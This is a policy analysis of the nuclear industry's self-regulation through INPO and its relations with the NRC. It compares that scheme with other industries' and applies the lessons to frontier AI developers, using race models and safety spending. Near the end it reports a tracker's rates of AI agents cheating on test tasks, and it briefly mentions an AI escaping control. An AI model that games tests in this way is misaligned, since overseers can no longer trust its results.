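### The division of work with the NRC

The NRC enforces legal requirements, while INPO encourages plants to exceed them. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO is not legally binding and leaves the NRC's powers intact. Under it, NRC staff may read INPO's inspection reports at the plant or at INPO's offices in Atlanta, and may watch a few inspections a year if the host company agrees. In return, the NRC intends to avoid inspections that duplicate INPO's.

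When INPO finds a weakness, the NRC normally leaves INPO to make sure the company corrects it. The NRC steps in only if the safety problem is significant and the agency has no other reasonable way to do its legal duty. If an INPO visit leads a company to discover that it has broken a rule, the NRC treats the violation as one the company found itself. INPO must make sure the NRC hears about any defect that the law requires the company to report. The NRC avoids citing INPO's training documents as a way to meet its rules, because that could turn voluntary guidance into law.

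A newer agreement, from 2013, was still in force at the meeting described in Cowdrey (2019), *Summary of the 2019 Annual United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission/Institute of Nuclear*. The NRC now seems ready to rely more on the industry. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But several new reactor companies have been reluctant to join INPO.

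### The dispute over secrecy

INPO's main argument for secrecy is that people speak more frankly in private. It originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found the wording so tactful that INPO seemed to be softening its criticism, because chief executives were nervous about how such reports could hurt them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later led INPO, said this made discussions of problems more open. Members also try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits.

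The courts have accepted a similar argument. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on significant events at nuclear plants. The NRC refused, and the dispute reached the D.C. Circuit in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The judges ruled seven to four that the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish. They reasoned that companies would stop cooperating if the government broke its promise of confidentiality. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 Under Critical Mass* (1993).

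The campaigners argued that the ruling would let an agency and an industry conspire to hide information, because the agency could accept as a voluntary submission what it had the power to demand. They alleged that the NRC had planned much broader compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the law does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that gives the public the most information. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, wrote in dissent that companies could now make a type of information confidential by withholding it for long enough, and that no court would check whether the secrecy was reasonable.

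The case concerned reports of events, but the public cannot see INPO's grades either. In 2007 INPO said that the number of plants graded 1 or 2 had stayed about the same while its standards had risen, which would mean that plants had improved. The public cannot check whether the standards really rose, or whether INPO gave a good grade to a plant that later got into trouble. In a letter in the NRC files, the citizens' group Retire Nine Mile One complained that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog, and that this removed the public scrutiny the law guarantees.

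INPO could publish the grades without revealing what employees had said. But a bad grade could alarm investors, neighbours and state regulators, so the chief executives who govern INPO would have reason to press for lenient grades. The early reports were tactful, which suggests that this risk is real.

Peach Bottom gives some support to the case for publicity. Pate had marked his letter private and confidential, and TMI-Alert reports that Austin resigned after it became public. Publicity may therefore have helped where years of private warnings had failed, though the shutdown was also putting pressure on the directors. Pennsylvania's governor spent months asking the company for information about the plant. In September 1988 the state ordered the company and INPO to release their files on it, and the company appealed.

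## Whether self-regulation made plants safer, and what it depends on

US reactors now shut down unexpectedly far less often than in 1980, and their workers receive far less radiation, but nobody has shown how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined at the start, so researchers have no non-members to compare with. Many chemical companies stayed out of their industry's scheme, and studies found that members did not cut pollution faster than non-members but may have had fewer accidents.

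### Reactor performance since 1980

The table's figures for the median plant come from *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body. The figures for total scrams and significant events come from the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. Significant events are those with serious safety implications, such as a shutdown with complications.

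The radiation figures come from the NRC's *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors, 1980* and Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (2026). Each figure is the total dose received by all the workers at a reactor, so ten workers who receive 0.1 rem each count as 1 person-rem.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
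|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams a year, median plant | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) |
| Share of full output the median plant could supply | 62.7% (1980) | 91.1% (2000) |
| Automatic scrams a year, all plants | Over 500 (1985) | About 50 (2007) |
| Significant events a year per plant | Almost 2.5 (1985) | 0.1 (2007) |
| Workers' dose per reactor, person-rem a year | 791 (1980) | 53 (2024) |

Most of the fall in scrams came before utilities sold any reactors. The median plant already had no automatic scrams in 1998, and the first transfers took place in July 1999. Divestiture therefore cannot explain most of the fall, although the prospect of competition may have contributed.

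Some of these gains are weak evidence of lower accident risk. Workers' radiation doses were high in 1980 partly because they were modifying plants to meet new rules after Three Mile Island. Doses later fell partly because refuelling outages have shortened by about two-thirds since the 1990s.

NEI also reports that, according to NRC risk models, fewer malfunctions and more reliable equipment have cut risk by a factor of three to seven at a range of representative plants. But the models use the malfunction and equipment records as inputs, so this is not separate evidence. They would also omit damage that nobody had found, like the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

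### Why INPO's share is hard to measure

Taylor and Wolak call INPO a major factor in the improvement, but many other things changed in the same years. The NRC tightened its oversight. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities had set up earlier, developed common safety guidelines and better inspection methods. Ownership became more concentrated, and some states began to reward plants for higher output. Staff also gained experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s.

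The organisations involved give different accounts of the cause. The NRC fact sheet and the agency's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) both list NRC reforms, such as resident inspectors and immediate reporting of serious events, and neither mentions INPO. NEI credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a greater focus on the largest risks.

According to Taylor and Wolak, a 1996 study by Paul David and two colleagues found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. INPO could have produced this pattern, because it puts the most pressure on weak plants, but the NRC also watches weak plants more closely. Some of the worst plants had probably just been unlucky in the 1970s and would have had fewer outages later anyway.

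Other countries provide only a rough comparison. Benson found that reactors have become more reliable worldwide since the 1970s, so US plants would probably have improved somewhat without INPO. US plants also became substantially more reliable than those in other rich countries, which would be consistent with INPO having helped. But foreign operators have had a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, since 1989, and electricity markets also differ between countries.

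A better test would compare malfunctions at plants INPO had just visited with those at plants still waiting for a visit, excluding visits brought forward because a plant was in trouble. At the 1985 rate of 500 scrams a year, about six years of records would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent difference. At the 2007 rate, it would take about sixty years. The test would also miss any improvements plants made because they knew a visit was coming. INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to check which plants it criticised and whether they improved.

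### The MIT simulation

For a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) used a computer to simulate how information flows between INPO and the industry, then linked this simulation to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Camacho reports that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output in the simulation.

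Such a result depends on the model's assumption about how much utilities learn from INPO. Suppose that 100 similar plants have the same 50 hidden faults, and that each fault has a 5 percent chance of appearing at any one plant in a year. A plant working alone would discover two or three faults a year. If the plants share reports, they will learn of almost every fault within the year. A plant that acts on 80 percent of the reports would then have about 10 faults left, compared with about 43 for a plant that acts on 10 percent.

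Real utilities do not always act on such reports. At Peach Bottom, the owner had not trained its operators on similar mistakes made at other plants. A simulation can estimate how much INPO would help if utilities learned from it, but not whether they did.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

US chemical companies adopted a scheme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association required its members to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. Many chemical companies did not belong to the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members.

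King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry association's scheme, over 1987–96, adjusting for each plant's size and products. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. In those years the association did not require outside inspections or expel companies that ignored its codes, so a company could benefit from the scheme's reputation without following them. The association later required outside certification.

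The results for accidents look better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied almost 3,000 plants over 1988–2001. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of about 69 percent. The codes may have worked better for accidents because an explosion destroys a company's plant and injures its staff, which gives the company more reason of its own to prevent one than to cut legal emissions.

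But the accident estimate depends on the assumption that government pressure over pollution affected accidents only by making companies more likely to join. The study used this pressure to allow for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. If companies under pressure also repaired dangerous equipment, the estimate is too high.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Airlines, aircraft manufacturers, pilots' unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s. Its members study accidents and shared flight data, estimate which safety measures would prevent the most deaths, and agree to adopt those measures. Airlines contribute flight-recorder data and pilots' confidential reports. The FAA generally does not punish pilots for honest mistakes reported this way.

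The team's work coincided with an 83 percent fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. As with INPO, there is no comparison group. The FAA also made some of the same measures compulsory, including cockpit systems that warn pilots when they are flying too close to the ground, so it is hard to separate the benefit of voluntary cooperation from that of regulation.

The team shows that direct competitors can share safety data. Airlines rarely compete on safety, so an airline loses few customers by helping a rival avoid a crash. Airlines would probably be less willing to share information about fares or planned routes.

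### The oil industry after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. The government then suspended deepwater drilling for several months, including by companies not involved in the accident. Oil companies therefore faced a shared risk like the one that had led utilities to create INPO.

James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, testified to the national commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, the commission urged the oil industry to create a safety institute modelled partly on INPO. It also described obstacles, including that oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear operators do and worry about revealing trade secrets to competitors.

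The commission wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group, because the API had often opposed stricter safety rules. But in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the API. INPO, by contrast, avoids public and legislative campaigns for nuclear power because they could make it seem less objective, according to its part of the NRC's 2026 national report.

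### What the schemes have in common

| Scheme | Who takes part | Who checks | What a careless company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US nuclear operator | INPO staff and visitors from other operators | A bad grade, trouble with insurance and action by the NRC |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members of the main trade association | Mostly the companies themselves | Almost nothing from the association |
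| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA | Analysts using shared data | FAA action if a measure becomes a rule |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Offshore companies that choose to join | Outside auditors | Government action if its safety system fails |

These schemes differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most, but they suggest that fear of a shared disaster is not enough to make self-regulation work. Chemical companies had that fear after Bhopal, yet their scheme did not speed up pollution cuts while it lacked outside checks and penalties.

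INPO combines several advantages that the other schemes only partly share. Its members are few enough to inspect closely, and consolidation has reduced the number of companies operating US reactors, from 45 in 1995 to 25 by early 2012 according to Taylor and Wolak. INPO can enter every plant, and its members run similar enough equipment to learn from one another's faults. The NRC can shut down a plant whose owner ignores INPO's warnings.

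In 1979 INPO had another advantage, because utilities sold power in separate territories at regulated prices. They lost nothing by helping one another.

### INPO and competitive electricity markets

Today many operators sell power in the same markets, so one company can profit from another's breakdown. If an outage at a rival's reactor raised the local price of electricity by $1 per megawatt-hour, a company selling 10,000 megawatts in that market would gain $7.2 million over 30 days. It would still have reason to help its rival if it expected useful advice in return, or if the fault could cause an accident that hurt the whole industry.

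Members still fund INPO. Its budget was $81.6 million in 2007 and about $110 million according to the NRC's 2026 report. Per reactor, the budget roughly kept up with inflation. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored plants' performance data continuously, instead of relying mainly on visits. Each monitoring leader covers about six plants, and INPO's staff look for small signs of decline.

It is unclear whether INPO can still make a reluctant owner spend money or shut down a reactor. Its most famous success, at Peach Bottom, came when the owner was a price-regulated utility and the NRC had already shut down the plant. INPO's dealings with merchant generators are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how those companies respond to private pressure.

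Taylor and Wolak worry most about very high prices. Power in most US markets cost an average of $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour at the time, but the price in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. A 1,000-megawatt reactor with operating costs of about $15 per megawatt-hour earns about $40,000 an hour at ordinary prices and almost $3 million an hour at that peak.

Suppose operators notice a worrying instrument reading just before five hours of peak prices. Stopping the reactor for those five hours would cost almost $15 million, compared with only about $0.2 million for five ordinary hours. The owner therefore has a strong incentive to wait, whereas under cost-of-service regulation it would gain little by waiting. Taylor and Wolak add that the danger could grow as reactors age, since most were likely to run for almost 60 years.

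They think such prices are very unlikely to endanger the whole industry at once, because prices peak at different times in different places. An owner that keeps a faulty reactor running also risks a much longer and more expensive breakdown. Hausman found no general rise in unsafe events after reactors were sold, but yearly averages could easily miss a few bad decisions made during price peaks.

Taylor and Wolak may also be too optimistic about price regulation. They argue that a price-regulated owner is unlikely to skimp on operating costs that its regulator would let it recover. Maine Yankee and Millstone both had regulated prices, but their owners still put off necessary work to save money.

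### Reactor startups and the NRC in 2026

In April 2026, Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors that belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. The pilot aimed for new reactors to sustain a nuclear chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Companies that run commercial plants hold a separate INPO membership, so a startup outside the supplier programme could still join INPO as a member when it has a plant to run.

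Startups have practical reasons to hesitate over INPO's system. Aalo Atomics told Camacho that it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. It also questioned how well INPO's model would suit those reactors, and INPO accepts that it developed around large conventional plants. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that businesses question any expense that does not directly increase their profits, and that newcomers, unlike established operators, have not seen INPO improve reliability.

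Jeff Place, an INPO executive, answered that one accident could damage the whole industry and that INPO's methods also save money. He said recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. The argument about saving money is probably weaker for a small reactor, which loses less revenue when it stops. A startup with no operating reactor has less to lose from an industry-wide shutdown than a company with ten, though an accident could end its chances of raising money.

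Not all of the startups are reluctant. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026, and Aalo, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programmes. The supplier programme had 11 companies. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more and begun talks with another five, and Place said these included most of the leading companies developing new reactors. Insurers rely on INPO's standards, which may give the others a reason to join.

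The rules startups are waiting for are also changing. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, the NRC has issued more than 20 draft rules under a 2025 executive order, and a separate proposal covers licensing very small reactors in large numbers.

The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often because its chair considers the industry's safety culture strong. Every reactor was in the NRC's top performance category at the end of 2019, which gives this view some support. Fewer routine inspections would also free staff to license new reactors.

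But INPO may have less influence if the NRC does less. In the earlier example, a one-in-eleven chance of being caught and losing $90 million in a shutdown was just enough to deter an owner from cutting care. If fewer NRC inspections halved that chance, the expected penalty would fall from about $8 million to about $4 million, and cutting care would be profitable even if INPO inspected as well as before.

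Nuclear policy specialists have raised a related concern about political pressure. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* summarises a February 2026 discussion whose participants concluded that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence. They suggested that INPO and NEI could publicly support a strong regulator. Relying more on INPO would leave the public with less information, because the NRC publishes most of its reactor inspection reports and INPO does not publish its own.

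## Do richer or less pressed AI developers take more care?

Costly rules or taxes on AI could drive out small developers and leave fewer, richer ones. Supporters of such policies can argue that the survivors would take more care. In most economic models of an AI race, risk rises with the number of competitors, but these models give much less support to the idea that money makes developers careful. There are too few developers to test either claim statistically.

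### The case for fewer, richer developers

In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago suggests a version of this policy, which would limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities.

A tax alone makes the remaining developers richer only if they take over the customers of the companies that leave. Suppose five developers each earn $10 billion a year and a new tax costs each $4 billion. If all five stay, each is left with $6 billion. If two leave and the other three split the $50 billion equally, each has almost $13 billion after tax.

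A larger developer also has more reason to pay for fixed-cost safety research, and Trout thinks this incentive matters a great deal in AI. Developers already refine training methods that improve their own products, but Trout notes that many experts expect more capable systems to need new scientific breakthroughs. Rivals could copy those breakthroughs, so a small developer would have little reason to fund the research.

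Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for a fatal mistake. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of wrongly judging a catastrophic system safe to release. With three developers deciding independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 6 percent, and with ten it is about 18 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it applies even if every developer means well.

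Finally, a developer with fewer rivals may feel less hurried. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. However, they were not running companies, and even when only two developers are racing, one of them is behind.

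### The case against

Customers and investors have less power over a developer if they have no good alternative to it. A government may also be unable to let it fail. Trout argues that officials increasingly treat AI as vital to the economy and national security, so a developer that caused a disaster might expect cheap loans, government contracts or help with the clean-up. It would then have less to lose from a disaster. Trout's brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggested that such help was quite limited, though the companies did rely on government emergency services.

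Market concentration also means that each mistake affects more people. A hidden fault in one developer's system affects all users at once if that developer serves everyone, but only a tenth of them if ten developers have equal shares, and those users can switch to a rival.

Whether fewer developers would be safer therefore depends partly on how widely the harm from a single error can spread. Each extra developer adds danger if one badly designed system could harm the whole world. But if a fault harms only the developer's own users, having several developers limits the damage, provided their systems do not share the same faults. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that similar technology also makes a race to release products too early more likely. In the paper's model, competition can also lead firms to hold back so they can learn from their rivals' experiments.

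### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race that later researchers have extended. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

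Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e · n)

With more teams, each one is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful, and the risk rises.

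The table applies the model's formulas to two invented settings. In the first, a team can overcome a large gap in capability by cutting corners (μ = 2, e = 1). In the second, capability matters more and teams are less bothered by losing (μ = 5, e = 0.5).

| Setting | What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting corners matters more | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
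| Cutting corners matters more | Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Cutting corners matters more | Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |
| Capability matters more | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Capability matters more | Its own capability | 3% | 1% |
| Capability matters more | Every team's capability | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

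When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Five teams are more dangerous than two only because the best two of five are likely to be closer in capability. Removing the teams in third place and below would not change the leader's safety level. This seriously weakens the argument that rules or taxes would help by driving out small developers, because two evenly matched large developers would still take almost no precautions.

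Leading AI developers seem closely matched. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best available combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years. A developer typically stayed in this group for only a few months.

### Later models

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part in a race between two states. If a state's score is ahead by d, it wins with probability

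1 / (1 + e^(−m·d))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99 percent if m is 10. A high m usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Publishing everyone's capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private, unless m is high.

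None of this shows what happens when developers have more money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the effects of money and the number of firms separately. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental work. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

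Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources may improve safety, according to UChicago News. Above a critical number, the effect reverses. Firms then race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. Dziuda's two proposals therefore depend on each other, since extra money could make a crowded race more dangerous.

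Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for the effect of competition. In the model, AI laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and going slower gives safety research more time. The risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between the figures are more informative than their levels.

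A laboratory in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. The threshold is 8.3 percent a month with three laboratories, including 7.5 percentage points from the contest for the prize, and 5.0 percent with two. If a common rule set the same pace for all the laboratories to maximise their joint payoff, the threshold would be 0.25 percent and the risk would be 6 percent. Going from three laboratories to two achieves only about a third of the reduction that such a rule would.

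Gan's model supports the idea that developers with more to lose take more care, but only for some kinds of wealth. In the main case, the business that each laboratory keeps if it loses the race is worth a third of the prize. If that business were worth as much as the prize, the risk with three laboratories would fall from 75 to 49 percent, a slightly larger drop than if one laboratory disappeared. If the prize grew in proportion, the extra wealth would not change the risk. A search or cloud computing business that would survive losing the race could therefore make a developer more cautious, whereas a high share price based on the hope of winning could do the opposite.

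More safety research reduces risk less than we might expect. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety instead of 5 percent, the laboratories would respond by developing faster, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar result from a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, in which investing in safety can even increase risk by encouraging earlier use of immature systems.

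All these results depend heavily on κ, which nobody has measured. Halving it reduces the risk to 49 percent, so an error in κ could matter as much as the number of laboratories. The model also leaves out income from customers, so it cannot show whether higher current profits would make a developer less hurried.

### Whether a shared catastrophe deters racing

Models disagree about whether a larger potential catastrophe makes every developer more cautious. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a developer waits or goes ahead, so its size doesn't affect the decision.

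*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion with a model in which two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. When the risk is low, both race. At intermediate levels they may race or slow down together. At high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing its behaviour. Slowing down can work because a firm's restraint affects what its rival does next. Slowing down together is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities, since one could build a lead before the other noticed.

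A simplified version of their model shows when both firms would gain from slowing down. Let G be the yearly growth in profits when both race, and let safety improve at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If any capability ahead of safety carries a constant yearly risk, keeping pace with safety is better for both firms when that risk is at least

(1 − g) · G

If racing would raise profits by 20 percent a year and safety improves at half speed, the threshold is 10 percent a year. Each firm must also resist the temptation to break away. Doubling both firms' profits at every date would leave the threshold unchanged, so greater wealth does not by itself produce more care in this model either.

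### AI compared with airlines and reactors

| | Airlines | US nuclear plants | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Mostly passengers and crew | In a major release, mostly neighbours | Customers in everyday failures; the general public in a catastrophe |
| What a failure costs the firm | Aircraft, claims and some lost bookings | Lost sales for as long as the reactor is shut | Often little unless customers notice |
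| Can a regulator stop operation? | Yes, the FAA | Yes, the NRC | No dedicated US regulator yet |
| Settled technology or race? | Mostly settled | Mostly settled | A race to build more capable systems |
| Can outsiders count safety? | Yes, though accidents are rare | Only through lesser events | Only through tests of particular behaviour |

Small AI failures, like airline accidents, affect the company's own customers. Trout points out that customers dislike false answers, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Competition should therefore encourage work on such faults. But customers would pay little extra to prevent a catastrophe that, like a reactor accident, mostly harmed other people.

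According to Hausman, the reactors that utilities sold ran more safely because outages were expensive. AI developers usually have a weaker incentive of this kind. A dangerous flaw in a model, like the corrosion at Davis-Besse, need not interrupt service, and the developer can often keep selling an older model while it repairs a new one.

A regulator's power to close a plant also gives reactor owners a reason to find problems early. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news outlet Transformer, describes three proposals in the US Congress that would create a regulator able to block dangerous AI models. None had become law by 4 December. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with aviation software, whose makers must document their work so that government inspectors can audit it. Checking an AI model's safety is largely up to the developer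 and the testers it hires. An AI system can also cause harm before it goes on sale, for example if it escapes control or someone steals it during development, whereas an aircraft puts few passengers at risk before it enters service.

The finding that profitable airlines have fewer accidents does not carry over directly to AI developers. The most important difference may be how each can use extra money. A struggling airline can use it to catch up on repairs, but not to win a race for a technology that might make its rivals irrelevant. An AI developer can spend it on computing power, either for safety work or to move faster in such a race.

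Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison stress that AI has many more uses, is harder to detect and is developing quickly in uncertain directions. Hatz replies that comparisons can still be useful if they show which policies would not transfer.

### Developers' finances and the race for market share

Trout tested whether developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many start-ups probably could not have. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have depended on whether investors would provide more money after a disaster.

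Anthropic has since gone public. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that investors bought about $81 billion of its shares in the offering. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, so $20 billion was only about 1 percent of its value. But market value is not cash, and it could collapse after an accident the company caused. And even the richest developer could not pay for a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars.

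Trout concludes that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay in full for the harm it causes, is not the AI industry's main problem. One reason comes from a thought experiment, which rests on intuition rather than evidence. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks and works for an AI insurance business, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

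Trout considers the race for market share more important. In early 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue, a price that makes sense only if they expected enormous growth. The company had spent about one and a half times its revenue on research and development. A start-up that grows too slowly can lose its investors, so its managers may fear falling behind more than a rare disaster.

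Greater wealth would ease a developer's fear of running out of money, but not necessarily its fear of losing the lead. The OECD found that the leading developers changed often, and that this affected large technology companies as well as specialised AI firms. The richest developers also resemble the large airlines in Rose's study, for which the link between profit and accidents weakened.

Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 percent wanted safety research to be given higher priority. These examples suggest that the industry as a whole spends too little on safety, but they do not show whether richer developers spend more than poorer ones.

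### Safety spending and test results

Outsiders have only rough estimates of how much developers spend on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Headcounts omit the computing power that safety research uses. They also depend on who counts as a safety worker, since making a model more reliable can improve both its safety and its sales.

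Tests of AI models provide more direct evidence. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

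Google's two models differ by about 55 percentage points, more than OpenAI's model differs from xAI's. Google's wealth cannot explain this difference. The company may have trained the models at different times, for different purposes or with different methods. Google comes third or last among the four developers, depending on which model represents it. Cheating in a test is also a doubtful guide to catastrophic risk, much as scrams are a doubtful guide to meltdown risk.

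Even if we could measure the safety of four developers perfectly, we would learn little about the effect of wealth. Chance alone would put four companies in the same order for safety as for wealth about one time in 24. In a simple regression on four companies, the correlation between wealth and safety would have to be at least 0.95 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The companies also differ in their leaders, products and research methods, and four observations are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of money. Even with thirty years of airline data, Rose found only a borderline result in the basic model.

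The effect of competition is even harder to estimate, because the leading developers all face much the same rivals at any one time. Comparing different years does not solve this, because the technology, the tests and the developers' finances also change.

Researchers could learn more by following each developer over time. They could check, for example, whether it tests a new model for fewer days when a rival has just released a better one, and whether that changes after it raises a large sum. Such a study would need consistent records of testing time, staff and computing power for dozens of releases, including models that developers use internally but do not sell.

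## Could AI developers police one another?

The leading AI developers are few enough to watch one another, but they lack most of the other conditions that helped nuclear self-regulation work. They compete over the methods an inspector would need to see, no industry body can punish a careless member, and the United States has no dedicated AI regulator. In 2026 several of their leaders called for shared limits but disagreed about who should enforce them.

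### The nuclear conditions applied to AI

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 45 in 1995, 25 by 2012 | Fewer than ten leaders, though the group keeps changing |
| Shared reputation | One accident could close every plant | Probably strong after a disaster, weak after smaller failures |
| Rivalry | Almost none in 1979, some now | Intense |
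| Secrecy of methods | Little to hide from other operators | Training methods are valuable trade secrets |
| Inspection | Regular visits by INPO staff and peers | Outside evaluators, by invitation |
| Sanctions | Bad grades and trouble with insurance | None from the industry's own body |
| Insurance | A mutual insures every plant | Catastrophes are mostly uninsured |
| Regulator | The NRC can close a plant | Government intervenes case by case |

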